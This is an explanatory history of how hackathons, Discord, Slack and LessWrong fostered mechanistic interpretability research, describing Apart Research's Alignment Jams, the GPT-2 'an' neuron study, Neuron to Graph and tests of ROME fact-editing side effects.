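# Hackathons, Forums and Chat Communities in the Growth of Mechanistic Interpretability

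## What interpretability research is and where its newcomers met

Mechanistic interpretability is research that tries to explain a neural network's behaviour by the computations inside it. The name dates from 2020, and for several years the field grew largely outside universities and journals. Much of that growth happened in informal venues, where people do, discuss or publish research without editorial peer review. The four that matter most are the weekend hackathons of Apart Research, an AI safety organisation; the Discord chat server of the open-source AI group EleutherAI; an open-source workspace on the chat service Slack; and the linked websites LessWrong and the Alignment Forum.

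### Inside a language model

A neural network is a long series of simple arithmetic operations whose outcome depends on a large set of adjustable numbers called weights. A training procedure sets the weights automatically, starting from random values and adjusting them gradually until the network does well on many examples. The network's builders can therefore look up every weight and still not know how the network arrives at an answer.

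A language model is a neural network that takes a piece of text and gives a probability to each token that could come next. Tokens are words, parts of words or punctuation marks from a fixed list. To write a sentence, the model picks a likely token, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

Most current language models are transformers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) described this design in a form suited to analyzing its parts. The model first turns each token into a list of numbers, a vector, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. A typical layer has several attention heads, which work in parallel and move information from one token's position to another's, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron). The MLP contains neurons, each of which combines the numbers at a single position into one new number. Each head and MLP adds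 its output to a running total for each position, called the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts the total into a score for every token in its vocabulary.

The arithmetic of one head fits on a line. Write xⱼ for the vector at position j. The head's output at position i is then

hᵢ = Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ M xⱼ

Here Aᵢⱼ is the share of attention that position i gives to position j, and M is a fixed table of weights. A determines where information comes from and M determines what information moves, and researchers can study the two separately.

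Elhage and colleagues began with the smallest possible transformers. A transformer with no layers sees only the current token, so at best it can learn which token tends to come next, as "Obama" often follows "Barack". In models with two attention layers, they found induction heads. An induction head looks back for an earlier occurrence of the current token and raises the score of whatever followed it, so a model shown A B A B A predicts B. These toy models had at most two layers, compared with 96 in GPT-3, and no MLPs. The team called its lack of progress on MLPs a major weakness of the work.

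### Activations, patching, circuits and sparse autoencoders

An activation is the number, or list of numbers, that a part of a network produces for a given input. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes a neuron in InceptionV1, an image-recognition network with around 10,000 neurons, that has high activations for cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic. Polysemantic neurons also make connections harder to interpret, because if a neuron with five meanings feeds another with five, the weight between them stands for 25 possible relations.

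Observing activations reveals only correlations. To test what causes a behaviour, researchers use activation patching, in which they copy an activation from one run of a model into another. Suppose a model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". If copying one head's activation from the Paris run into the Rome run makes the model answer "Paris", that activation carries information that determines which city the model names.

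A circuit is a group of components in a network that together perform one identifiable task. In InceptionV1, for example, neurons that detect wheels and windows feed a neuron that detects cars. Showing that a circuit exists can take a lot of evidence. Olah and colleagues gave seven arguments that a family of neurons detects curves. They rotated images that excited one neuron and found that it stopped firing as the neuron for the next orientation started. They also set a replacement's weights by hand, based on their account of the mechanism, and it behaved much like the original. Even so, they did not rule out that something other than curves might occasionally activate these neurons.

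Polysemantic neurons make circuits hard to read. Researchers try to solve this with sparse autoencoders, small networks trained to split a model's activations into many features, few of them active at once. Applied to the layer that holds the cat-and-car neuron, a sparse autoencoder should ideally produce one feature for cat faces and another for car fronts. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), two academic specialists in language models, point out in *Mechanistic?*, their history of the field, that the method assumes that features combine linearly and are naturally sparse, and that checking its results causally takes a lot of resources. Kevin Der and two co-authors still consider sparse autoencoders a valuable tool in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026).

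### From Distill to the Transformer Circuits reports

The research programme behind these ideas started at OpenAI with work on images. *Zoom In* opened a series called the Circuits thread, which ran from March 2020 to April 2021 on Distill, an online journal known for interactive articles. Olah's team claimed that networks consist of understandable features, that weights join the features into circuits, and that similar features and circuits recur in different networks. They called these three claims speculative and compared them with the three that Theodor Schwann made about cells in 1839, one of which turned out badly wrong.

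Chris Olah, who led the work, also coined the name. According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, he wanted to distinguish circuit analysis from saliency methods, which highlight the pixels that most affect a network's answer and were increasingly doubted. Researchers have since used "mechanistic" in several competing senses.

The Circuits thread was already partly an informal venue. Contributors organised it through an open channel on Distill's Slack, and *Zoom In* invited any interested reader to join. People without a project could ask there for a small one. Previous authors decided which new articles to include, and an uninvolved editor stepped in only if they disagreed.

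Distill announced a hiatus in July 2021. Its editors granted that peer review, in which editors use reports from independent specialists to accept, correct or reject a manuscript, can catch errors, filter out weak papers and give junior researchers feedback they may not get elsewhere (Distill, 2021). But they doubted that it did these things well enough to justify the labour. Their volunteers were burning out, having sometimes put more than 50 hours into improving a single early article. The editors expected most papers to do better as self-publications, with colleagues commenting informally beforehand. Olah and Nick Cammarata, who had both co-written *Zoom In*, helped draft the announcement.

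By the end of 2021, several people from the Circuits thread were at Anthropic, another AI company, and had moved from studying image models to studying language models. They published their reports on their own website, the Transformer Circuits Thread, because Distill was on hiatus. "A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits", by Elhage and colleagues, was published first, on 22 December 2021, with exercises, rough video talks and a description of Garcon, the company's software for examining large models. The paper contained the first explicit definition of mechanistic interpretability, an attempt to "reverse engineer the detailed computations performed by transformers". From then on, the field's most influential research appeared on a company website without journal review.

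### The shortage of ordinary ways in

Researchers can use informal comments from colleagues in place of peer review only if they have colleagues, and readers of the Transformer Circuits reports in 2022 often had none nearby. People usually enter a research field through a supervisor, conferences and shared software, all of which were scarce in interpretability at the time.

There were few supervisors because the field was small. In the documentation of TransformerLens, a free software library for reading and changing the internal values of language models, Neel Nanda writes that so many easy problems remain open because there aren't enough people. In April 2024, Olah and four co-authors still described the field as small, though growing quickly, in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates*.

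Most of the existing meetings were for university researchers, who had studied the insides of language models since about 2016. Their BlackboxNLP workshop began in 2018 and became one of the most popular at the main conferences on natural language processing (NLP). Saphra and Wiegreffe report that many of these academics did not know the newer mechanistic interpretability community existed. Its members often came from outside NLP, or from outside machine learning, drawn by the argument that language models might threaten humanity's survival and that understanding them would reduce the danger. Until mid-2023 they mostly shared their work on forums, Discord and Slack, or at invitation-only workshops. Saphra and Wiegreffe are academics themselves, so they tell one side of the history, though they consulted Olah and Nanda. Their account suggests that a student in 2022 could have entered interpretability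 through a university, but that people who came through AI safety tended not to notice that route.

The lack of suitable software was a more obvious obstacle. After leaving Anthropic, where he had worked on the Transformer Circuits research, Nanda tried to continue independently and became "extremely frustrated" with the public tools. Plenty of open-source software could run or train a model, but very little could inspect its internals. In response, Nanda built TransformerLens, first called EasyTransformer, with an interface modelled on Garcon.

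The effort was worthwhile because the experiments needed little computing power. Nanda tells newcomers in his documentation that a small model in a notebook on Colab, Google's service for running code in a web browser, is enough for many important open problems. Elhage and colleagues had already learned a good deal from two-layer models. Someone with a laptop and a free weekend could do real research if others supplied a problem, the tools and feedback on the result.

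Field-building is deliberate work to bring people, skills, tools and money into a research area. In 2023, Daniel Filan introduced Nanda on AXRP, his podcast on AI safety research, as an independent researcher who was producing resources "to help build the field". The ML Alignment & Theory Scholars programme (MATS), which began in 2021, did similar work, but it selected its participants and required much more of them than the informal venues did. Saphra and Wiegreffe count it among the main points of entry for people from outside machine learning.

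### The four venues

Of these venues, only LessWrong and the Alignment Forum are older than mechanistic interpretability. LessWrong started in 2009 as a community blog about clear reasoning. *A Brief History of LessWrong* reports that activity had fallen so low by 2016 that some declared the site dead, and that a team under Oliver Habryka relaunched it in 2017. The same team built the Alignment Forum for technical research on keeping AI systems in line with human values. In *Announcing the new AI Alignment Forum*, Habryka (2018) listed helping new people get started as a core goal. However, the Forum's 2021 FAQ, *How do I get started in AI Alignment research?*, put full membership at about 50 to 100 people and directed everyone else to LessWrong, from which members could promote good posts.

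EleutherAI began as a Discord server for people who wanted to build an open copy of GPT-3, and later made interpretability one of its research programmes. Apart Research's hackathon series was under way by the autumn of 2022. *Results from the language model hackathon*, the write-up of one weekend event, advertised the next one, *The Interpretability Hackathon*, which Esben Kran and Nanda hosted with Apart Research that November. The Slack workspace grew up around software. In the TransformerLens documentation, Nanda invites users to share their projects there, and Bloom and Chanin (2024) send users of *SAELens*, a library for training sparse autoencoders, to the same workspace for support.

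| Venue | Who ran it | Began | Who could join | Public record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apart Research's hackathons | Apart Research, with guest hosts and local groups | By autumn 2022 | Anyone, including people who do not code | Project reports, ratings and results |
| EleutherAI's Discord server | EleutherAI, a non-profit since 2023 | July 2020 | Anyone, though learners should mainly observe | Chat inside the server; papers, models and code outside it |
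| Open-source Slack | Volunteers around TransformerLens and related tools | In use by mid-2023 | Anyone with the public invitation link | Little beyond the software, since messages stay in the workspace |
| LessWrong and the Alignment Forum | Habryka's LessWrong team | 2009 and 2018 | LessWrong: newcomers welcome; Forum: members, or others after review | Dated posts with comments and vote scores |

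The differences in the last column limit what anyone can now find out. A forum post from 2022 is still online with the objections to it, but a Slack conversation that changed someone's experiment has usually left no public record. The evidence for the history of these venues is therefore uneven. That history raises three questions: whom the venues recruited, how results circulated and who checked them, and which words and working habits spread.

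### Timeline, 2020 to 2026

Formal publication caught up with the informal venues over these years without displacing them. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a review by Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), has authors from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, EleutherAI and other non-profits, and universities such as Harvard and MIT. It came out in January 2025 and appeared in a peer-reviewed journal that September. Anthropic still publishes on its own site. RSS Parrot's *Transformer Circuits Thread*, which automatically relays the site's feed, includes a July 2026 paper on the internal representations that the company's Claude model can report on and control.

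| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| March 2020 | Olah and colleagues publish *Zoom In* and open the Circuits thread on Distill |
| July 2020 | Connor Leahy, Sid Black and Leo Gao found EleutherAI as a Discord server |
| April 2021 | The Circuits thread ends |
| July 2021 | Distill announces its hiatus |
| December 2021 | Anthropic publishes the first Transformer Circuits paper |
| August 2022 | Nanda opens the public code repository of TransformerLens |
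| November 2022 | Apart Research holds its interpretability hackathon |
| Early 2023 | EleutherAI becomes a non-profit research institute |
| October 2023 | Anthropic publishes *Towards Monosemanticity*, on sparse autoencoders, and Zac Hatfield-Dodds links it on LessWrong |
| 2024 | ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, hosts a workshop on mechanistic interpretability |
| January 2025 | The *Open Problems* review appears |
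| March 2025 | Anthropic publishes *Tracing the Thoughts of a Large Language Model* |
| September 2025 | *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* publishes the review by Sharkey and colleagues |
| July 2026 | Anthropic publishes *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* |

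## How Apart Research's interpretability hackathons ran and what they produced

At Apart Research's hackathons, small teams carried out and wrote up a research project within a weekend. Apart called the series the Alignment Jams and ran it on itch.io, a website for independent video games. Hobbyists use the site for game jams, in which they build a game over a few days. Apart used the site's game jam system unchanged, so itch.io counted the research reports as games and ranked them by votes.

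The first Alignment Jam, in September 2022, was about studying the behaviour of language models without examining their internals. In the announcement, *Black Box Investigations Research Hackathon*, the organisers described the event as a test of whether hackathons could produce real results, make participants more confident as researchers and bring people into AI alignment on a large scale. Twenty-nine people signed up and 15 took part.

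### One weekend, step by step

Apart announced its first interpretability hackathon about two weeks ahead. The organisers hoped for mid-career professionals but accepted anyone, and they encouraged people with only a few free hours to come. Participants in an earlier hackathon in September had worked 17 hours on average, and one had won a prize while also attending a retreat that weekend. The organisers believed the pressure to perform at a top level was driving people out of AI safety, and they wanted the weekend to be fun.

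Participants signed up by creating an itch.io account and joining the event there. Because about half of September's sign-ups had not shown up, the organisers asked people to cancel if they could not come. Teams had one to six members. People without a team could look for one on Discord or in GatherTown, a virtual meeting space, and local AI safety or machine learning groups could host sites where participants worked together in person. Esben Kran, then Apart's chief executive, later advised other organisers to match people by project idea, which had worked better than matching them by background.

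On Friday evening Nanda gave a 90-minute talk on the mechanistic interpretability of transformers, using EasyTransformer, the first version of TransformerLens. Apart also supplied starter code. Kran wanted participants to be able to turn such material into a project worth submitting by running two commands or working through a notebook in a web browser. Participants could have submitted the starter code as their own work, but Kran reported that this rarely if ever happened. Teams without a project idea could choose one from an online list, which included reconstructing a network's input from its activations.

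The teams then worked until Sunday afternoon. Alignment Jam (2022) advertised 48 hours of research, though the entry window on itch.io was only about 44 hours. Kran has defended the weekend as the right length, saying that one-day events had never worked well except for brainstorming and that people who had three weeks spent less time on their projects than people who had a weekend. Some participants who still had no working code on Sunday morning won the top prize that evening.

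Each team uploaded a PDF report describing its findings and what they meant for AI safety. Participants then rated one another's projects, giving up to five stars on each of five criteria. Each participant had to rate five assigned projects before choosing others, which kept people from scoring only the work they already liked.

| Criterion | Weight | What participants judged |
|---|---|---|
| ML Safety | 2 | How well the team argued that its result helps with long-term alignment and the understanding of neural networks |
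| Interpretability | 1 | How much the field learns from the result, for instance through a new method |
| Novelty | 1 | Whether the result is new and surprising |
| Generality | 1 | Whether the team tested its hypothesis on more than one or two prompts |
| Reproducibility | 1 | Whether someone else could easily repeat the work, for instance from documented code |

The judges made the final choice of winners, who presented their projects at a ceremony on Sunday evening. Every entry had a public page with its scores and space for comments. On the page for *Interpretability at a glance*, by Åslund, Hanspal and Kori, another participant praised the idea as ambitious but urged caution about claims that something is impossible.

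### November 2022 in numbers

The hackathon of 11 to 13 November 2022 drew 147 sign-ups. About 70 people submitted a total of 25 entries, working online and at sites in Paris, London, Aarhus, Tallinn and Atlanta.

Participants gave the 25 entries 217 ratings, an average of about 8.7 each, though one entry received none. Each rating scored an entry on all five criteria. The prizes totaled $2,200, or $88 per entry. If November's submitters worked as long as September's participants had, the prizes came to less than two dollars per hour of work, so money is unlikely to have been the main attraction.

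Itch.io lowers the scores of entries with few ratings, so that one enthusiastic voter cannot lift a project to the top. The published figures fit the rule

adjusted score = raw score × √(n/m)

where n is the number of ratings an entry received and m is the median for the event. Entries with at least m ratings keep their raw score. In November the median was nine, so the eight ratings of *Interpretability at a glance* turned its raw 3.50 for novelty into 3.50 × √(8/9) ≈ 3.30.

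The two judges, Kran and Nanda, agreed only partly with the participants. When the five adjusted scores are combined using the published weights, the judges' four choices rank third, fourth, fifth and eighth among the entries. The participants' favourite, which led on safety and tied for first on interpretability, averaged 3.81 out of 5, but the judges did not place it. Their first choice averaged 3.31. The entries ranked third to fifth were within 0.02 points of one another, a difference far too small to be meaningful with about nine ratings each.

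The entries Apart Research lists go well beyond the language models in Nanda's talk. One team examined why Whisper, OpenAI's speech recognition model, repeats itself when a recording ends in silence. Others studied a network that plays Connect Four, an agent trained on slot machines, and image patches that change how an Atari-playing agent behaves. Several entries stayed close to published work. One checked for induction heads in another small model. A winning team studied backup heads, which are attention heads that take over a function when researchers disable the heads that normally perform it, and found that further heads step in when the backups are also disabled.

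Four days after the event, Apart published the results with Nanda's comments on each winner. Nanda was enthusiastic about Alex Foote's automated method for pruning a text down to the words that activate a neuron, but pointed out that Foote had mistakenly varied words on both sides of the one where the activation peaked. In GPT-2-style models, a neuron's activation at a token depends only on that token and the ones before it, so changing the later words was "totally meaningless". Other participants, many of them beginners, could easily have missed this.

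### The "an" neuron

Apart held its second interpretability hackathon from 20 January 2023, again with Nanda. It had 11 sites, up from five in November, but only 15 entries, down from 25, so the same $2,200 came to about $147 per entry. According to Alignment Jam (2023), six entries came from online teams. This time the organisers supplied a report template and asked each team whether it wanted to work towards publication. Five said yes, eight said maybe and two said no.

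The best-known result came from Joseph Miller and Clement Neo, who worked at a shared office in London. They asked how OpenAI's GPT-2 language models predict "an" rather than "a". The choice depends on the sound of the next word, but GPT-2 produces one token at a time. To predict "an" correctly, it must already have computed something about a word it has not yet produced.

They first needed a prompt for which the model's top prediction was "an", which was surprisingly hard to find. They gave up on GPT-2 Small and moved to GPT-2 Large, which has 36 layers. The prompt that worked mentions climbing a pear tree and picking a pear, then ends with "I climbed up the apple tree and picked". The model gave "an" a probability of 64%. Without the opening sentence about the pear, it tended towards other continuations, such as "picked up".

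Miller and Neo used the logit lens to find where in the network the preference arises. This technique converts the residual stream after each layer into token scores, or logits, as though the model ended there. They plotted the score of "an" minus the score of "a" and saw a large jump at the MLP of layer 31.

They then tested for causes with activation patching. They stored the activations from the apple prompt and ran a second prompt in which a lemon tree replaced the apple tree, so that the model predicted "a". Into this second run they copied the stored activations of one layer at a time, and measured the recovery

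R = (D_patched − D_lemon) / (D_apple − D_lemon)

where D is the score of "an" minus the score of "a" in each run. R is 1 if the patch restores the full preference for "an", 0 if it changes nothing and negative if it makes matters worse. Two MLPs stood out, those of layers 0 and 31. Researchers already knew that the first MLP matters for almost everything GPT-2 does, so layer 31 was the interesting one. Patching it gave R = 0.49.

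Neurons in the same MLP do not feed into one another, so Miller and Neo could also patch them individually. Patching neuron 892 of layer 31 alone gave R = 0.50, slightly more than patching all 5,120 neurons in the layer, so the others added nothing overall. It remained unclear where the other half of the preference came from, though they suggested that later layers might add to the score of "a" in the lemon run in a way that the patch barely affects.

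A result from a single pair of prompts could be a fluke, so they ran the model on about ten million tokens of varied text. They grouped the neuron's activations into narrow ranges and counted how often "an" was the top prediction in each. The share rose with the activation until "an" was always the top prediction. The prompt had been so hard to find because the model rarely predicted "an". The word occurred about 12,000 times in the text, but the model predicted it only about 1,500 times.

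The neuron's weights suggested how it works. Write w for its output weights, the vector that the neuron adds to the residual stream for each unit of activation, and e for the embedding of a token, the vector by which GPT-2 represents it. GPT-2 scores a token by taking the dot product of the final residual stream with that token's embedding. Leaving aside a normalising step, a neuron with activation a therefore changes the token's score directly by

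a × (w · e)

Miller and Neo called w · e the congruence of the neuron with the token. Neuron 892 had by far the highest congruence with "an" of any neuron in the model, and the tokens it was most congruent with included variants such as "An". In effect, when the neuron is active, it adds the embedding of "an" to the running total.

They next tried to find other neurons from the weights alone. Their first candidate, a neuron for "though", also predicted "however", and its graph was much messier. They therefore searched for neuron-token pairs in which no other neuron was as congruent with the token and no other token was as congruent with the neuron. They ranked these pairs by how far their congruence exceeded that of the next-best neuron and the next-best token. In each of the top five pairs, the neuron's activation correlated strongly with the model predicting that token.

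"We Found An Neuron in GPT-2" did not claim to answer its original question of how the network works out that "an" is needed. It identified only a neuron that raises the score of "an". When a reader asked what activates the neuron, Miller and Neo replied that the residual stream begins to line up with the neuron's input weights around layer 16, with no single layer mainly responsible. They also said they did not know whether congruence measures how far a neuron predicts a token. Several weaker neurons together, or attention heads, might do the same job, or later layers might cancel the neuron's effect.

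Another reader asked why Miller and Neo had chosen to study "a" versus "an", since the task was convenient and the result could have come from p-hacking (trying many similar analyses and reporting the one that worked). They first explained that their prompt's style followed an earlier study of GPT-2. When pressed on the choice of task, they said they had not had much reason for it. It was the first thing they had looked at, they were excited to find a mechanism in a single neuron, and the project had begun at a 48-hour hackathon.

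If it was their first task, they had no failed tasks to leave out. But they had searched for a prompt and changed models until "an" was the top prediction, so the patching result depends on a selected example. The test on ten million tokens doesn't depend on that choice, so it better addresses the concern about cherry-picking, although it shows only a correlation.

Nanda had reviewed the weekend version in *Identifying semantic neurons, mechanistic circuits & interpretability web apps*, Apart's report on the results. Nanda found the patching convincing but called the rest "weaker evidence and not very principled". Nanda had not seen anyone seriously apply activation patching to single neurons before and was surprised that it worked so cleanly. The team had multiplied an activation by minus one and called this ablation, and Nanda pointed out that ablation means setting it to zero. Nanda also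 suggested extra tests, including plotting the neuron's activation over other text and measuring its direct effect on token scores. Miller and Neo included both kinds of test in the longer version they posted on LessWrong on 11 February. That post has 143 points, the highest vote score in LessWrong's *Alignment Jam* (2023), a list of posts that came out of the hackathons.

### The other January entries

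The judges also rewarded Chris Mathwin and Guillaume Corlouer, who used an automatic search tool, ACDC, to find the circuit in GPT-2 Small that predicts "he" or "she" from a name earlier in the text. The circuit reached 65% of the full model's performance with 5% of its components, counting each attention head at each token position as one component. Nanda thought the 5% figure made the result look better than it was, because most tokens in the sentences probably had no bearing on the pronoun, which ruled out many components from the start. Nanda would also have compared each name with one of the opposite gender. The team compared it with "That person", so the search mixed components that recognise a pronoun is due with components that work out which one.

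Judges ranked Michelle Lo's *Automated Identification of Potential Feature Neurons* third, but participants ranked it 12th on safety. Lo's program picked out neurons that respond to related words and used GPT-3 to describe what the words had in common. Nanda checked one description and found it too vague, because the neuron responded to the number 1 in "Page: 1" in one particular document format.

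Two further entries show how awkward it was to compare the research reports. *Trafo Mech Int on the web!*, by Heimersheim and Ng, let users draw the field's standard plots on a web page without any programming. Participants ranked it first for reproducibility and 12th for novelty. One judge loved it but did not know how to compare it with the others for a prize, since it was not really research. *TraCR-Supported Mechanistic Interpretability*, by Kran (the organiser), ElliotJDavies and h6, compared a trained transformer with one that a compiler had built from a written program. Participants ranked it first for both safety and novelty, but on only four ratings. Nanda made the final decision, and the project was not among the four winners.

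### Later interpretability events

Apart announced a third interpretability weekend with Nanda, for 14 to 16 April 2023, in *Join the AI governance and interpretability hackathons*. Lausanne AI Alignment's *AI safety Hackathon*, an invitation to a local site at the Swiss university EPFL, calls it the seventh Alignment Jam. Teams now had until early Monday to submit, and the overall score no longer gave safety double weight. Only nine projects were entered, and they received 32 ratings, an average of 3.6 each, so a single rating could move a project several places. *Solving the Mechanistic Interpretability challenges* describes how two participants used an Alignment Jam that spring to attempt a pair of published puzzles.

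There is little evidence that Apart Research ran an interpretability hackathon in mid-2023. A contributor to an online table of open interpretability problems described work done "during a hackathon this July" on how models continue sequences such as "1 2 3 4". The contributor had found components that several such tasks share, including one attention head, but did not give the year or name the host.

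Later events had narrower themes, often set by a partner. Adam Shai announced a hackathon for 1 and 2 June 2024 on computational mechanics, a theory from physics about what a system must track to predict a process as well as possible. In late 2024, teams used tools from Goodfire, an interpretability company. AISIG's *Reprogramming AI Models Hackathon*, the invitation to a site in Groningen, listed the themes as finding and altering features inside a model, building tools for this and visualising the results.

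Martian, another company, chose routers as the theme for the weekend of 30 May to 1 June 2025. Routers are programs that decide which of several AI models should handle a request. Apart Research's *Apart x Martian Mechanistic Router Interpretability Hackathon* presents routing as an alternative to a race for ever larger single models, and welcomes people with no experience of AI safety. Trajectory Labs' *Apart x Martian Mechanistic Router Interpretability Hackathon* records 15 attendees at one local site.

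That September Apart worked with ARENA, a training programme for AI safety engineers, on a hackathon. The in-person event was open only to members of LISA, a London centre for AI safety research (ARENA, 2025). Each team could claim $400 in cloud computing credits.

| Date | Theme or partner | Recorded size |
|---|---|---|
| November 2022 | Interpretability in general, with Nanda | 25 entries, about 70 submitters, five sites |
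| January 2023 | Mechanistic interpretability, with Nanda | 15 entries, 11 sites |
| April 2023 | Interpretability, with Nanda | Nine entries |
| July 2023 (probable) | Interpretability | One contributor's note |
| June 2024 | Computational mechanics | Two days |
| Late 2024 | Goodfire's tools for altering model features | Up to $2,000 in prizes |
| May–June 2025 | Routers, with Martian | 15 people at one site |
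| September 2025 | Open problems in interpretability, with ARENA | In person, LISA members only |

### Interpretability's share of the series

Three of the first seven Alignment Jams focused on interpretability. The others covered language models, AI testing, AI oversight and AI governance. Apart Research reported 34 participants and 11 projects for the testing event in December 2022. The governance event in March 2023 required no programming and received 47 entries, more than any of the three interpretability events.

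By November 2025, Apart Research counted 45 hackathons. Seven of the events in the table certainly belong to that total, and the July one would make eight, so interpretability accounts for 16% to 18% of the series, down from 43% of the first seven events. The share fell even if the table is missing a few interpretability weekends, since it would take another 11 to bring it back to 43%. But interpretability also became a method within events on other themes. *Finding Deception in Language Models* describes a June 2024 hackathon on deception, where the opening talk covered both methods that look inside a model and methods that test only its behaviour.

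Apart also counted more than 5,000 participants and 485 reports, or about ten people per report. Teams at the early events had at most six members, so the participant count must include many people who never submitted anything. In November 2022 there were about six sign-ups but fewer than three submitters per entry. The number of reports is therefore a better measure of how much research was done.

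As the series grew, it moved towards other risks. Apart held a weekend hackathon with more than 1,000 participants in November 2025, one on AI manipulation in January 2026 and one on biosecurity in April 2026. Interpretability researchers continued the original format without Apart. For the *Mechanistic Interpretability Hackathon 4* (2026), held from 5 to 7 June, Victor Levoso and others gathered teams on a Discord server and collected their projects on itch.io. They used the site's ordinary voting and offered no prizes.

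## From a weekend project to a paper or a job

Two of the four winning entries from November 2022 became research papers within about six months. Both teams kept their weekend idea, rebuilt the method behind it and took on co-authors. Of the two judges, Kran co-wrote both papers and Nanda co-wrote one.

### From pruned text to neuron graphs

Alex Foote entered the hackathon alone. To find out what a neuron responds to, researchers usually read the passages of training text that activate it most strongly, but these can be a thousand tokens long and mostly irrelevant. Foote's program took the core sentence of such a passage and removed words one by one, looking for the shortest string that still produced a similar activation. It then used BERT, a language model that fills in blanks, to replace each remaining word with likely alternatives, and measured the neuron again. Some replacements kept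 the activation high and others made it collapse, which showed what the neuron responded to.

Nanda objected that words after the activation's peak cannot affect it. Foote's main example was a neuron that responded to a scrap of figure-reference code from a journal article. The five strings listed as activating it all scored 2.90 and began with the same nine characters. The neuron had probably peaked before the strings diverged, in which case changing their endings could not have affected the score.

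In *N2G* (Neuron to Graph), Foote, Nanda and colleagues (2023) reversed the procedure. The new program finds the token with the highest activation and removes the text after it, for the reason Nanda had given. It also removes the text before that token, then restores the earlier tokens one at a time, nearest first, until the activation is at least half its original value.

The program next measures how much each remaining token matters:

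Iₖ = 1 − a_masked / a

Here a is the neuron's activation on the key token, and a_masked is its activation when a meaningless padding token replaces token k. I is 0 if masking token k changes nothing and 1 if it reduces the activation to zero. The team set the threshold at 0.75, so a token counted as important only if masking it removed more than three quarters of the activation. BERT then suggests substitutes for the important tokens. *Neuron to Graph* (Foote, Nanda and colleagues, 2023), the longer version published in May, kept a substitute only if the neuron retained at least half its activation.

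Finally, the program merges all the strings into one graph, which starts at the activating token and works backwards through the earlier tokens that the activation depends on. Unimportant positions become wildcards that match any token. One graph describes a neuron that activates on "except" when any of several other words comes before it. Each path through the graph stores an activation strength, so a program can run the graph on new text and predict where the neuron will fire. Researchers can then score the graph against the neuron's real behaviour, which they cannot do with an impression formed by reading examples.

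Foote and colleagues built a graph for each of the 18,432 neurons in a six-layer model. This took about 48 hours on a single graphics processor, or roughly nine seconds per neuron. For each neuron, they collected the 20 passages that activated it most, made the graph from ten and tested it on the other ten. They measured precision (the share of predicted firings that really happened), recall (the share of real firings that the graph predicted) and F1, which combines the two. For comparison, they tested a lookup table that recorded the strongest activation each token had produced in the neuron, ignoring context.

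| Layer | Graph: precision | Graph: recall | Graph: F1 | Lookup table: F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (first) | 0.67 | 0.84 | 0.68 | 0.53 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.37 |
| 5 (last) | 0.38 | 0.68 | 0.37 | 0.27 |

The graphs beat the lookup table in every layer but became much less accurate in the later ones, where neurons tend to respond to abstract concepts that a list of exact tokens captures poorly. The conditions were also favourable, because the team chose a type of model whose neurons are unusually likely to have one meaning each and tested only on text that activates them strongly.

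The team also searched the graphs for tokens that appeared both as context and as triggers, and found a neuron that responds to repeated sequences of almost any kind. When they compared the graphs, they found 60 pairs of neurons with nearly the same behaviour. One pair, a neuron in layer 1 and another in layer 4, had identical graphs.

### Loud facts

The second entry was about ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), a method for changing a single fact in a language model without retraining it. ROME alters the weights W of one MLP layer by adding a matrix built from two vectors:

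W′ = W + u vᵀ

For an input x, the edited layer produces its old output plus (v · x) u. If the edit is meant to make the model place the Louvre in Rome, v is chosen to match the model's internal representation of the Louvre and u to push the answer towards Rome.

Jason Hoelscher-Obermaier and two teammates made this edit in GPT-2 and then gave the model the prompt "Louvre is cool. Barack Obama is from", which it completed with "Rome". The team called such edits "loud facts" because any mention of the Louvre triggered them, even when the question was about something else. They also found that ROME's edits did not extend to their logical consequences. After a model was edited to output that Michelle Obama is married to Trump, it did not output that Trump is married to Michelle Obama. Nanda was most excited by the loud facts and encouraged the team to write them up, but noted that ROME's metrics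 were better than those in other papers on editing.

ROME's developers had tested for side effects with CounterFact, a collection of 21,919 false statements to edit into a model. Each edit comes with "neighbourhood" prompts about other subjects with the same original answer. For an edit that places the Louvre in Rome, one might be "The Eiffel Tower is in". The Neighbourhood Score is the share of these prompts for which the edited model still gives the true answer, Paris, a higher probability than the inserted one, Rome. But the prompts never mention the Louvre, so they do not trigger the loud fact. The score also compares only two words, so it misses a rise in the probability of a related word such as "Vatican".

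Hoelscher-Obermaier, Persson and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting Edit Failures In Large Language Models*, dropped the question of logical consequences and dealt with these two gaps. Their benchmark, CounterFact+, puts the edited statement in front of each prompt, as in "The Louvre is in Rome. The Eiffel Tower is in". They also added a metric that covers every word in the vocabulary, the Neighbourhood KL divergence:

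NKL = Σ_w P(w) log( P(w) / P*(w) )

P(w) is the unedited model's probability that the next word is w, and P*(w) is the edited model's. NKL is zero if the edit changed nothing on that prompt, and grows as the two sets of probabilities differ more.

They tested ROME, its successor MEMIT, and constrained fine-tuning. MEMIT spreads an edit over several layers, while constrained fine-tuning is a simpler method that continues ordinary training on one layer within tight limits. The table gives the Neighbourhood Scores for two open models, GPT-J (six billion weights) and GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion).

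| Editing method | GPT-J, old test | GPT-J, new test | GPT-2 XL, old test | GPT-2 XL, new test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.83 | 0.63 | 0.78 | 0.52 |
| Fine-tuning | 0.79 | 0.54 | 0.71 | 0.38 |
| ROME | 0.79 | 0.33 | 0.76 | 0.14 |
| MEMIT | 0.82 | 0.40 | 0.77 | 0.32 |

On GPT-J, ROME's score fell by 0.46 on the new test, but the unedited model's score also fell by 0.20, possibly because a model that has just read "Rome" tends to repeat it. Subtracting that 0.20 leaves a side effect of 0.26 for ROME, compared with 0.05 for fine-tuning. Among the editing methods, MEMIT scored best on the old test and fine-tuning scored best on the new one.

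NKL compares the edited and unedited models on the same prompt, so it largely avoids the repetition problem. NKL still rose about fivefold for ROME on GPT-J and elevenfold for MEMIT, but only 1.6-fold for fine-tuning. Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues did not recommend fine-tuning as a replacement, because it works less well when someone rephrases the edited fact. They tested only one edit at a time and did not test conversations.

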